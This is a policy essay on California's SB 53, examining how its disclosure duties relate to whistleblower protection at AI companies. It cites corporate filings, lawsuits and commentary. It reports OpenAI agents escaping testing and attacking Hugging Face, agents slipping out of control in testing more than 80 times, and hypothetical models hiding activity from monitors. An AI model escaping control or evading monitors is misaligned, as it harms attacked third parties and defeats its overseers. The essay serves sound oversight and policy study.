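In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By the end of September it had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

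California sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Like the Midas Project, the complaint accuses OpenAI of giving the public misleading assurances about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one of the alleged failures concerns the continuous monitoring that the Preparedness Framework calls for. As of early December 2026, neither of the Midas Project's allegations seems to have led to a public ruling or an SB 53 penalty.

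Both episodes support the view that disclosure rules can substitute for whistleblowing, whether or not OpenAI broke the law. A small nonprofit compared a specific promise with a specific document and made the company defend itself, without needing an employee to leak anything.

The method has worked on other companies too. Gallagher recounts that in August 2025, before SB 53 existed, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

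### Other advantages of required reports

Disclosure rules require companies to report at set points, such as a model's release. Readers know when a report is due and roughly what belongs in it, so they can notice when something is missing. But when no whistleblower comes forward, outsiders can't tell whether the company has nothing to hide or its employees are afraid.

Regular reports also reveal gradual changes that few people would risk a career to expose. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, although it still rarely did so. It later disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Neither fact is a scandal, but officials need both to understand where the technology is heading.

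A series of reports should also let readers compare companies, though so far only roughly. Each developer chooses its own categories and thresholds, and OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its current scores directly with those in earlier cards. But readers can still use one company's report to see what another leaves out, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz did in July when he observed that Anthropic's cards contain a lot that OpenAI's lack (Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*).

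Finally, a company with a legal duty to report must do so even if no employee is willing to come forward. The engineer in the earlier example might lose her job and spend years in court if she did. The company can also draw on all its test records, while she may have seen only a few of them.

### Dangers outside the required categories

The incident categories in California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the law's first year. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI later told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Unless those events met the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, the company had no duty to report them as such.

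A company's own framework can narrow the coverage further. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it deploys externally, but to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. It also says it is still at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation.

Those who see disclosure rules as a substitute for whistleblowing can reply that these are drafting faults. The Legislature could require companies to report near misses, as the state recommended in November, which would leave whistleblowers fewer such events to reveal. Defenders of this view can also argue that SB 53's special protection for safety staff has a similar gap, because it depends on much the same definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who reported a lesser danger would have to rely on the general statute, which protects reports of suspected violations of law.

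This reply works for dangers that lawmakers have already listed. But they write the categories before they know what the next models will do, and an employee who sees a new danger can report it before the law is amended, even if the law protects her poorly.

### Missing sections and false results

The Midas Project could see that OpenAI had left out the tiers. If OpenAI had written "Tier 1" beside loss of control, nothing would have been missing, and readers could not easily have learned whether the tests supported that tier. A company that publishes a complete but false report can look more compliant than one that honestly leaves a section blank.

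The same limit applied in the February dispute. Outsiders could argue about the framework's wording as well as anyone, but OpenAI's defense also depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. Its evidence for that consisted of proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. If some of those experts had doubts, only they or their colleagues could have revealed them.

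Companies have an incentive to skew such judgments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. His account still matters because it came from inside the company, and readers could not have learned of this pressure by comparing Anthropic's documents.

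Several things make outright falsehood risky. SB 53 prohibits it, outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, and the Astra card includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organization Apollo Research. Companies also publish results that embarrass them, as OpenAI did on monitorability. But a company that admits one bad result may still withhold a worse one, and outsiders can't repeat tests on a model the company hasn't released.

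Even an innocent error can be impossible to detect from a disclosure alone. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. They had no bearing on catastrophic risk, and outsiders could perhaps have found the mistake by running the test themselves, but not by reading the card.

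### Reports that arrive too late

Companies publish transparency reports when they release a model, which may be long after their staff begin using it. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes how it tightened its internal safeguards after the Hugging Face attack and paused work that did not yet meet them. The public read about this on the day of release. An employee who thought the work was unsafe could have told an official while it was still under way.

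A related problem in the February case was that OpenAI published its narrower reading of the safeguards in the system card that accompanied the release, so critics could not challenge it beforehand. Gallagher points out that no independent body could have resolved the dispute before the model shipped. Readers can also be slow; the Midas Project's September analysis covered a report that OpenAI had published in June.

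The deadlines for incident notifications start to run only when a company discovers the incident, and OpenAI says that it learned of its agents' attack days afterward, when Hugging Face told it. Someone who thinks disclosure rules can substitute for whistleblowing can fairly answer that an employee can't report what nobody at the company has noticed. However, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape in the preceding weeks. Whistleblowing would not have helped if the company missed the signs, but if some employees saw them and their managers ignored them, an insider could have warned officials before any reporting deadline started to run.

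### Readers who can act

Outsiders do examine these reports. Four days after OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card, Mowshowitz published a section-by-section review of it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Calvin and Johnston compared the company's account with its published thresholds. Both told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

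But these readers are writers and advocates, who can embarrass a company but can't make it hand over its records. The Attorney General can demand those records. After California passed its 2025 AI laws, his office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain, lawyers at Jenner & Block. His only public lawsuit over these matters came after a cyberattack, although the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 nine months earlier. The small fine gives him little leverage, and perhaps little reason to assign scarce staff to a missing table.

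Investigators also may not get the records they demand. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Investigators can seldom learn from a required report which internal records exist, whereas an employee may be able to name the test, the date and the people who saw the result. The employee would report to the same office, though, so a shortage of capable investigators would weaken both whistleblowing and disclosure.

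## How a duty to disclose gives employees something to report

California law connects disclosure rules to whistleblowing. An employee usually needs a violation of law to report, and SB 53's disclosure duties are new legal requirements that a company can violate.

### The gap in the general statute

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, whether to a government agency or inside the company (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). It also bars employers from adopting policies that stop employees from reporting.

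Before 2026, an AI company could do many dangerous things in California without breaking any law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol, for example, may clearly pose a risk but "may not violate any existing laws". An employee who told the Attorney General about it would have been reporting a broken promise, which section 1102.5 does not cover unless the promise had legal force.

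Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal so that the old statute applies without amendment. SB 53 does both, but its protection for reports of danger covers far fewer people.

### Early versions of the idea

In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in *Time* that frontier developers disclose more about their systems and that the law protect whistleblowers at these companies. The two disagree about much else in AI policy, but their article presented both measures as parts of one transparency program.

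The state's working group took up the legal gap in 2025. Its draft report seemed to suggest protecting employees who reveal risky conduct that violates company policy. Bullock and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, objected that such a rule would "perversely discourage" companies from adopting strong policies, since each promise would give employees another thing to report. They preferred the test in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, under which the employee must reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The final report kept the reference to company policies but suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports.

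In July 2025 Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance with its own framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. This is the simplest way to connect disclosure to whistleblowing, since it adds one new offense and no new whistleblower statute. SB 53 goes further by making it illegal for a large developer to depart from its framework, even if it never lies about doing so.

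Bullock and Arnold's objection therefore applies to SB 53 too. A company that keeps its framework vague to avoid penalties also leaves its employees little to report.

### What any employee can now report

LawAI lists the violations that SB 53 created and that employees may therefore report with protection:

- a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework;
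- a failure to notify the state of a critical safety incident on time;
- a failure to follow the framework, or to publish a justification after materially changing it;
- a missing or incomplete transparency report.

An employee doesn't have to work on safety to report any of these. The enacted text in the AGORA archive expressly preserves the right, under section 1102.5, of employees outside the specially protected group to report violations of the act. LawAI writes that employees now have legal protection for the first time when they correct a company's statements about its safety framework, but only if they go to the authorities.

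The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the bill amended. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill dated September 11, they complained that it rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry" and argued that existing law already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. They were right about violations. Once the disclosure duties became law, section 1102.5 would have protected people who reported breaches of them even if SB 53 had never mentioned whistleblowers. But that protection depends on the duties. If a company has no duty to notify the state of an incident, an employee who reveals that it kept quiet has not revealed anything unlawful.

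This is the clearest legal reason to regard the two measures as complements. In the worked example, a mandate that halved the share of hidden hazards made whistleblowing more valuable only if it also more than doubled the chance that an insider speaks up. SB 53 gives employees a new reason to speak up, though nobody has measured how many more of them now do.

Every limit on the company's duty also limits the employees' right. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the state said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. If OpenAI had told nobody, an employee could not have cited the missing notification as a violation of SB 53. She would have needed another law, perhaps the unfair competition or nuisance statutes the state later sued under.

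### Reports of danger when no law is broken

SB 53 protects a smaller group, "covered employees", when they report a danger that involves no violation. They are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

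It is a high bar. As LawAI points out, the wording suggests that an employee could not use this right to report a risk of 49 deaths. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press in December 2025 that an employee would need "a crystal ball". The business groups also objected to the wording. They argued that researchers disagree about what is risky, so a company could not know in advance which of its activities an employee might lawfully report.

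A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, and any employee can report a skipped test or a false statement that has hurt nobody. The act's list of incidents, most of which require injury, determines which employees are covered but doesn't limit what they may report. The Public Press also reported that the act protects employees only after someone has been hurt, except when they predict a catastrophe, which understates the protection. An employee who believed the newspaper's account might well stay silent.

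Abra Ganz, a researcher on AI risk, and Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), make a more basic criticism in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. They write that companies must summarize their risk assessments but need not report the specifics of a danger, or update an assessment when they discover a new danger, until harm has occurred. The act thus leaves employees to report concrete dangers, and they may lose their careers for doing so.

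Here whistleblowing substitutes for a disclosure that the law does not require. If the Legislature amended the law to require companies to report such dangers, employees at companies that complied would have fewer of them to reveal. But a company that kept quiet would be breaking the law, which would make whistleblowing there easier, because any employee could report the violation, including the many who are not covered.

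### One skipped test, two routes

Suppose the engineer who discovers that her company skipped a promised test works for a large developer. The company's framework commits it to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. She maintains the software that schedules tests, and her logs show that the company released its latest model without running this test.

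She can use section 1102.5. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, so the logs give her reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. She doesn't have to know whether the model is dangerous. It also doesn't matter whether maintaining test software makes her a covered employee. She can go to her manager, the Attorney General, OES or another government agency. If the company claimed in its system card that the test took place, she can also report that false statement.

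If the framework instead promised tests for biological risks only "where appropriate", her logs would no longer clearly show that the company had broken its word. If it hadn't, and had published nothing misleading, she would have to use the narrower route, which requires her to be a covered employee and to reasonably believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A missing test is weak evidence of such a danger, because it shows only that the company doesn't know whether the danger exists. She would need more evidence, such as a bad result from an earlier version of the model, and the skipped test might have provided it.

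The promise may also be in a document other than the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of January 12 (OpenAI, 2026) gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as its first example of an AI safety concern that staff may raise. Four months later, OpenAI designated a different document as its SB 53 framework. An employee who learns today that the company skipped a step required only by the Preparedness Framework can still raise it under company policy, but she may no longer be reporting a violation of the act. The law might still protect her if she was mistaken about which document binds the company, but a court would have to agree that her mistake was reasonable.

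At a smaller frontier developer, skipping a promised test would not by itself violate SB 53, since only large developers must have a framework. The engineer would have to show that the company had misled people about catastrophic risk or about how it manages that risk.

### How late amendments narrowed the bill

SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill and gained its disclosure duties later. When Senator Scott Wiener announced those duties in July 2025, he said the bill would keep its whistleblower protections, which then covered contractors as well as employees. Most of the narrowing of those protections came between September 2 and September 5, about a week before the final hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The table compares the enacted law with the summer version, as described by Wiener and in an earlier committee analysis. The remaining rows come from the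 committee's September list of changes.

| | Before the September amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Protected | Not protected |
| Deaths needed for a "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50, counting serious injuries |
| Incidents a company must report | Some categories did not require actual harm | Most require death, injury or a catastrophe |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | OES |
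| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Prohibited unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |

The lower casualty threshold brings more dangers within the bill's reach, but several cuts outside the whistleblower section still affected whistleblowers. When the Legislature limited which incidents companies must report, it also limited which reporting failures employees can expose. Auditors would have checked from inside whether companies followed their frameworks, so dropping the audits left more of that work to employees.

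It isn't clear who asked for the changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee released only letters sent to other committees. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade association, and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the result. He told the newspaper that if too many people had these protections, more people would use them unfairly, and that the companies had legitimate trade secrets to protect. This concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press but less persuasive for reports to the Attorney General, who must weigh trade secrets before passing on a report.

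### Contractors and uncertain coverage

Contractors' loss of protection matters most for testing. According to the Assembly committee, the amendment removed protection from auditors and from outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A transparency report must describe how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the act does not protect evaluators who tell the state that the description is false. Ganz and Koch add that companies can use nondisclosure agreements to forbid them to speak.

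Contractors have partial remedies. LawAI suggests that those who work full-time for one company for a long period could argue in court that they are employees. OpenAI's policy goes further than the law, since it covers anyone who provides services to the company and states that they may report to outside authorities without giving notice. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cautions that internal policies generally don't create enforceable rights unless they explicitly state that they do.

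Nobody knows exactly which employees are covered. According to LawAI, a broad reading includes everyone in information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. That could exclude someone who writes the company's transparency reports, even though she is well placed to notice a false one. She could still report the falsehood under section 1102.5, so the uncertainty matters mainly for employees who want to report a danger but can't point to a violation. Those are also the reports for which an employee most needs to know in advance whether she is protected.

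### Good-faith statements

The September amendments added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose the testing team wrongly tells executives that a test was completed, and the executives say so in a system card. Their statement is false, but it may not be illegal. An employee who knows it is false may not know what the executives believed.

The exemption weakens her position less than it might seem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation, and doesn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. The exemption also applies only to statements, so the company still broke the law by skipping the test, even if it described the matter honestly afterward. And once she has told the executives, they can hardly repeat the claim in good faith, so the company loses an excuse it might otherwise have used against the state.

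### The price of retaliation

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower and up to $1 million for the violation she reports. Suppose, for illustration, that employees' fear of being fired lowers the chance that the state learns of a violation from 50 to 10 percent. If the violation carries the maximum fine, the company's expected penalty falls from $500,000 to $100,000, which saves it 40 times the maximum fine for retaliation.

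LawAI notes that the employee can sue for damages in addition to the fine, and these damages could be large for a well-paid engineer. SB 53 lets a covered employee who wins recover her legal fees. She can also ask for an early court order against the retaliation, and the judge must consider whether refusing it would frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force while the company appeals.

Luskin is less reassured, because the act doesn't specify back pay or compensatory damages, and she expects long and expensive litigation over what employees can recover. The act does preserve remedies under other laws, but it doesn't address a threat that mattered at OpenAI. William Saunders, a former employee, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff could lose their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. A court might treat such a clawback as retaliation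 if it followed a protected report, but an employee with millions of dollars at stake may not want to test that in court.

### Two offices

Companies report incidents to OES, while covered employees report catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee tells the Attorney General that her company never reported an incident, his office has to ask OES whether that is true. The act permits but does not require the two offices to share reports.

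LawAI finds the arrangement odd but notes a partial way around it. OES is a government agency, so any employee can report a violation there under section 1102.5. It is harder for either office to act on a report of danger alone. According to LawAI, OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. If an employee can point to a broken disclosure duty, the Attorney General has grounds to sue. Without a violation, the report may achieve nothing, even if the employee is well protected.

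LawAI also criticizes the outside channels for not guaranteeing confidentiality. The Assembly committee describes a partial safeguard that requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. When an employee uses it, the company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

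The quarterly updates may matter more than the anonymity. A manager who skipped a test could otherwise ignore one engineer's complaint, but the updates should bring it to the directors within about three months. The directors then can't easily claim ignorance if the company publishes a false report. LawAI sees the updates as a check on the reporting channel, because they show directors how the company handled each complaint.

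SB 53's reporting channel is meant to be anonymous, but LawAI observes that if only a small safety team may use it, the company can probably guess who wrote a report, and the act doesn't explicitly forbid the company to try. An employee may use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If the company identifies her and a court finds her belief sincere but unreasonable, she may have no claim under the act.

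OpenAI says it has had an anonymous "Integrity Line" since April 2024, well before the act. AIWI judged OpenAI's 2026 policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It also found that the policy did not commit OpenAI to monthly updates throughout an investigation or to quarterly reports to directors, though AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do these things in practice. The policy does not limit which employees may use the line for concerns under SB 53, which AIWI took as a sign that OpenAI may treat all its employees as covered.

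A legal duty can also change how OpenAI handles an internal report under the policy. OpenAI treats a violation of law as misconduct, which its investigators examine by gathering documents and interviewing people. For an "AI safety concern", the compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which is not a formal investigation under the policy. An engineer who reports a skipped test as a breach of SB 53 therefore has a better claim to an investigation than one who reports it only as a safety concern.

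AIWI warns employees to get legal advice before using any internal channel. It cites research finding that over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. That figure would be high even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones, because most employees probably report internally first.

### Why companies might tell staff what they have filed

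Incident notifications are confidential, so employees can't look up whether their company has sent one. An engineer who knows of an incident but hasn't heard about a notification may reasonably conclude that the company is breaking the law and report it to the Attorney General, even if the company has sent one. LawAI points out that companies can avoid these mistaken reports by telling employees what they have filed.

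A company that showed its staff the documents it files with the state would make its disclosures easier to check. Engineers who handled an incident could compare the notification with what they saw, and researchers who assessed the risks of an internal model could tell whether the summary sent to OES accurately reflected their work. A company has reason to share accurate filings with its staff and to restrict access to misleading ones. The act doesn't require companies to share them. If it did, employees would be able to correct the information the state receives.

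### Figures on use

There are no official figures yet on how often employees use these channels. The Attorney General's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will include only reports that covered employees made under SB 53's whistleblower chapter. They need not include a report by an accountant or product engineer about a false statement under section 1102.5, so they could miss much of the whistleblowing that the disclosure duties made possible. They will also leave out reports that stay inside a company.

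Companies have published little themselves. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to report how often people use its channel. AIWI says that Anthropic has informally provided some information, in a review with METR, about the use of its system. AIWI has urged the company to do so regularly.

The available numbers concern other kinds of whistleblowing. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 anonymous disclosures by AI insiders between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about safety. AIWI selected the cases, so they don't show how common such disclosures are, but they outnumber all the named whistleblowers it had documented over nearly a decade. Many insiders apparently still prefer anonymity to relying on legal protection.

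Employees may also doubt that officials would understand them. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of employees at frontier companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, and the survey predates most of California's efforts to hire AI experts. If employees still lack that confidence, SB 53 may have given them many more violations to report without making them think reporting is worth the risk.

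## False, incomplete and missing disclosures: who could find them

If whistleblowers are mainly a backstop for disclosure rules, they should matter most at companies that break the rules and have little to reveal at companies that obey them. We can test this by asking which worrying facts would stay hidden even if every developer complied perfectly with SB 53.

A disclosure can fail to inform its readers in six ways. It may contain a false statement, omit something the law requires, or mislead with true statements. The company may lawfully redact the important passage or file it in confidence. It may commit to so little in its safety framework that it has little to report. Or it may have no duty to disclose the relevant fact. Perfect compliance would end the false statements, the illegal omissions and most of the misleading true statements, but the other three problems would largely remain.

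### False statements

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022 using an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two companies had a joint safety board to review such models before release, and he said it had not approved the test. A Microsoft spokesman denied this, saying the tests in India had used no OpenAI models. After the article appeared, Microsoft changed its account and confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

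Users in India could notice that Bing gave strange answers, but unlike people inside the two companies, they had no way to tell which model produced them or whether a board had approved it. Microsoft's denial may have been an honest mistake, which SB 53 would excuse if it was also reasonable. But the company corrected the denial only after an insider publicly contradicted it.

Under SB 53, a comparable falsehood would be a system card that reports a bioweapons test the company never ran. Outsiders could run a similar test on the released model, but they couldn't learn from the result whether the company had run one before release. An engineer with access to the test logs could find out, and she would be protected if she reported it, as in the earlier example of the skipped test. This fits the backstop argument well, because the law already requires the company to tell the truth, and if it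 did, she would have nothing to report.

### Omissions the law forbids

Outsiders can notice an omission mainly when the missing information was supposed to be public. Anyone can see that a system card lacks a section, which is how the Midas Project built its case against OpenAI. But suppose a model hides its activity from the company's monitors in a way that meets the act's definition of a critical safety incident, and the company never notifies OES. The public can't see which notifications OES has received. OES knows only that it received none, which would also be true if there had been no incident.

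Outsiders sometimes learn of an incident because it affects them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI, reports that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The list includes neither employees nor mandatory notifications, which is some evidence that neither works well yet. But a model that deceives its developer on the developer's own computers may leave no traces for a victim or an outside researcher to find, so if the company keeps quiet, an employee may be the only possible source.

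Any employee can report that silence as a violation, and can do the same if the company leaves an assessment out of its quarterly summary of risks from internal use. OES could notice that a whole summary was missing, but probably only someone who had worked on an omitted assessment would know that it existed.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99 percent of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. This is true of requests made in a single message. The same team found that refusals fell to 70 percent when users spread the request over several messages, and the published summary leaves that out. (The numbers are invented.)

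A skilled outsider might discover the weakness by experimenting with the model, but not if the company used it only internally. An employee on the testing team would know both figures. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements as well as false ones, so the act would protect her if she had reasonable cause to think the summary was misleading. Whether a summary is misleading is harder to judge than whether a test took place. The company could reply that the act requires only a summary, and that every summary leaves something out.

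The ban may also lead companies to say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the risk of liability gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't avoid the subject in their transparency reports, but they can in interviews and blog posts. If a company says nothing instead of making a misleading claim, it no longer misleads the public, but an employee who knows the truth has no statement to correct.

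### Lawful redactions and confidential filings

A reader of a redacted report knows that something is missing but not whether it matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, illustrates how much a company may want to remove. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment was voluntary and not a filing under SB 53. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, so readers had the judgment of an outside organization that had seen the evidence.

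SB 53 doesn't require a company to show an independent reviewer the full text of what it redacts or summarizes. The company can often avoid redacting anything, because it has to publish only summaries. It must justify any redaction, but it doesn't have to justify leaving something out of a summary unless the omission makes the summary misleading.

An employee who has read the full text may conclude that the company blacked out a passage to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect a trade secret. Such a redaction would be a violation, and the law would protect her if she reported it. If the redaction is proper, there is no violation to report, and secrecy may be the right choice. For example, a passage explaining how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help criminals.

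An official reads confidential filings, so an employee adds most when the filing is wrong or the official doesn't understand it. SB 53's protections for employees may fail where federal secrecy is involved. Under the enacted text in the AGORA archive, the act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. This exception covers the entire act, including those protections.

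### Frameworks that promise little

Suppose two companies each find, in one of five tests, that a new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. One company's framework requires it to delay release after any such result. The other's requires it to "consider relevant test results when deciding on mitigations". Both release their models on schedule and accurately summarize their tests. Only the company with the firm commitment has broken the law.

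Outsiders can see that the vague promise is weak, but not how much danger the company accepts because of it, since the transparency report gives only a summary. An employee might know that the model's help was unusually good, or that the testing team had asked for a delay. But the company has made no false statement that she could correct and has broken no promise. If she reveals the danger, she is the original source of that information.

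SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it penalizes broken promises but sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A company can also weaken an existing promise, and nobody has to approve its justification. It has 30 days to publish the new version, so staff may work for up to a month under weaker rules than those on its website. An employee who told the Attorney General about the change on the tenth day would not be reporting a missed deadline, but she might be reporting a misleading statement if the company still claimed to follow the old version.

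Have companies actually promised less because of the law? Their revisions in 2025 and 2026 offer only partial support for this view.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. SB 53 can't explain this revision, because the bill contained no disclosure duties until July.

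In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to hold back more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while others pressed ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic had already put its SB 53 commitments in a separate compliance framework, as Gallagher reported, so breaking the promise would probably not have violated the act's requirement to follow that framework. The timing is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the promise to escape liability.

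The company's later statements are consistent with its stated reason. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models, based partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that he was eager to work on shared measures, though he saw drawbacks in the one Pachocki suggested. A company risks little by welcoming a limit that nobody has yet adopted. But if a large developer wrote such a limit into its SB 53 framework, crossing it early would be illegal, and any employee could report the violation.

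Anthropic and OpenAI each keep separate legal and voluntary frameworks, which is better evidence of the law's effect because companies trying to limit their liability would be expected to do this. But OpenAI's legal framework is broader than its voluntary one, so the law seems to have led OpenAI to address a wider range of dangers while giving it a reason to keep its promises about them loose.

Higher penalties alone could make the problem worse, because a company that faces a larger fine for breaking a promise has more reason not to make one. Stronger enforcement could then increase the number of dangers that only insiders can reveal. The two measures would then be complements, but because of an undesirable side effect.

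California could instead set minimum standards itself. The recommendations California's governor released in November would do this and add independent testing. The vague company in the example might then be violating a state standard, and any of its employees could report the violation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail required in frameworks as a choice California can make while implementing the current law. Ganz and Koch go further and say that OES can already specify the details of required assessments. The act tells OES to set up a way to receive summaries of those assessments, but it doesn't expressly let the agency decide what goes into them.

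### Models below the computing threshold

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026). The compute threshold in SB 53 also covers reinforcement learning, so most of that year's Claude models appear to fall below it.

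Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan's "most" allows for some that exceeded it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold and that several of its Opus models did not. But most of SB 53's duties apply to frontier models, not to everything a frontier developer makes.

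| SB 53 provision, for a large frontier developer | Model above 10^26 operations | Model at or below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover the model | Need not cover it |
| Transparency report | Required at release | Not required |
| Notification of critical safety incidents | Required | Encouraged |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Applies | Probably does not apply, since the act defines this risk in terms of frontier models |
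| Protection for covered employees who report catastrophic danger | Applies | Applies |

The last row differs because the employee section covers all foundation models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. A covered employee who reasonably believes that one of the smaller Claude models poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe may report it to the Attorney General, even though SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to report it to anyone. A colleague outside the covered group has no such right, because the company breaks no law by not reporting the danger. If a developer has never begun to train a model above the threshold, SB 53 doesn't protect its safety staff either.

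Nearly identical models can also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If the company then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the model slightly, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the new version needs a transparency report.

More efficient training has the opposite effect. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods cut the computing needed to a third. A company could then train an equally capable and no less dangerous model with 10^26 operations, which would not trigger SB 53 because the act requires more than that number.

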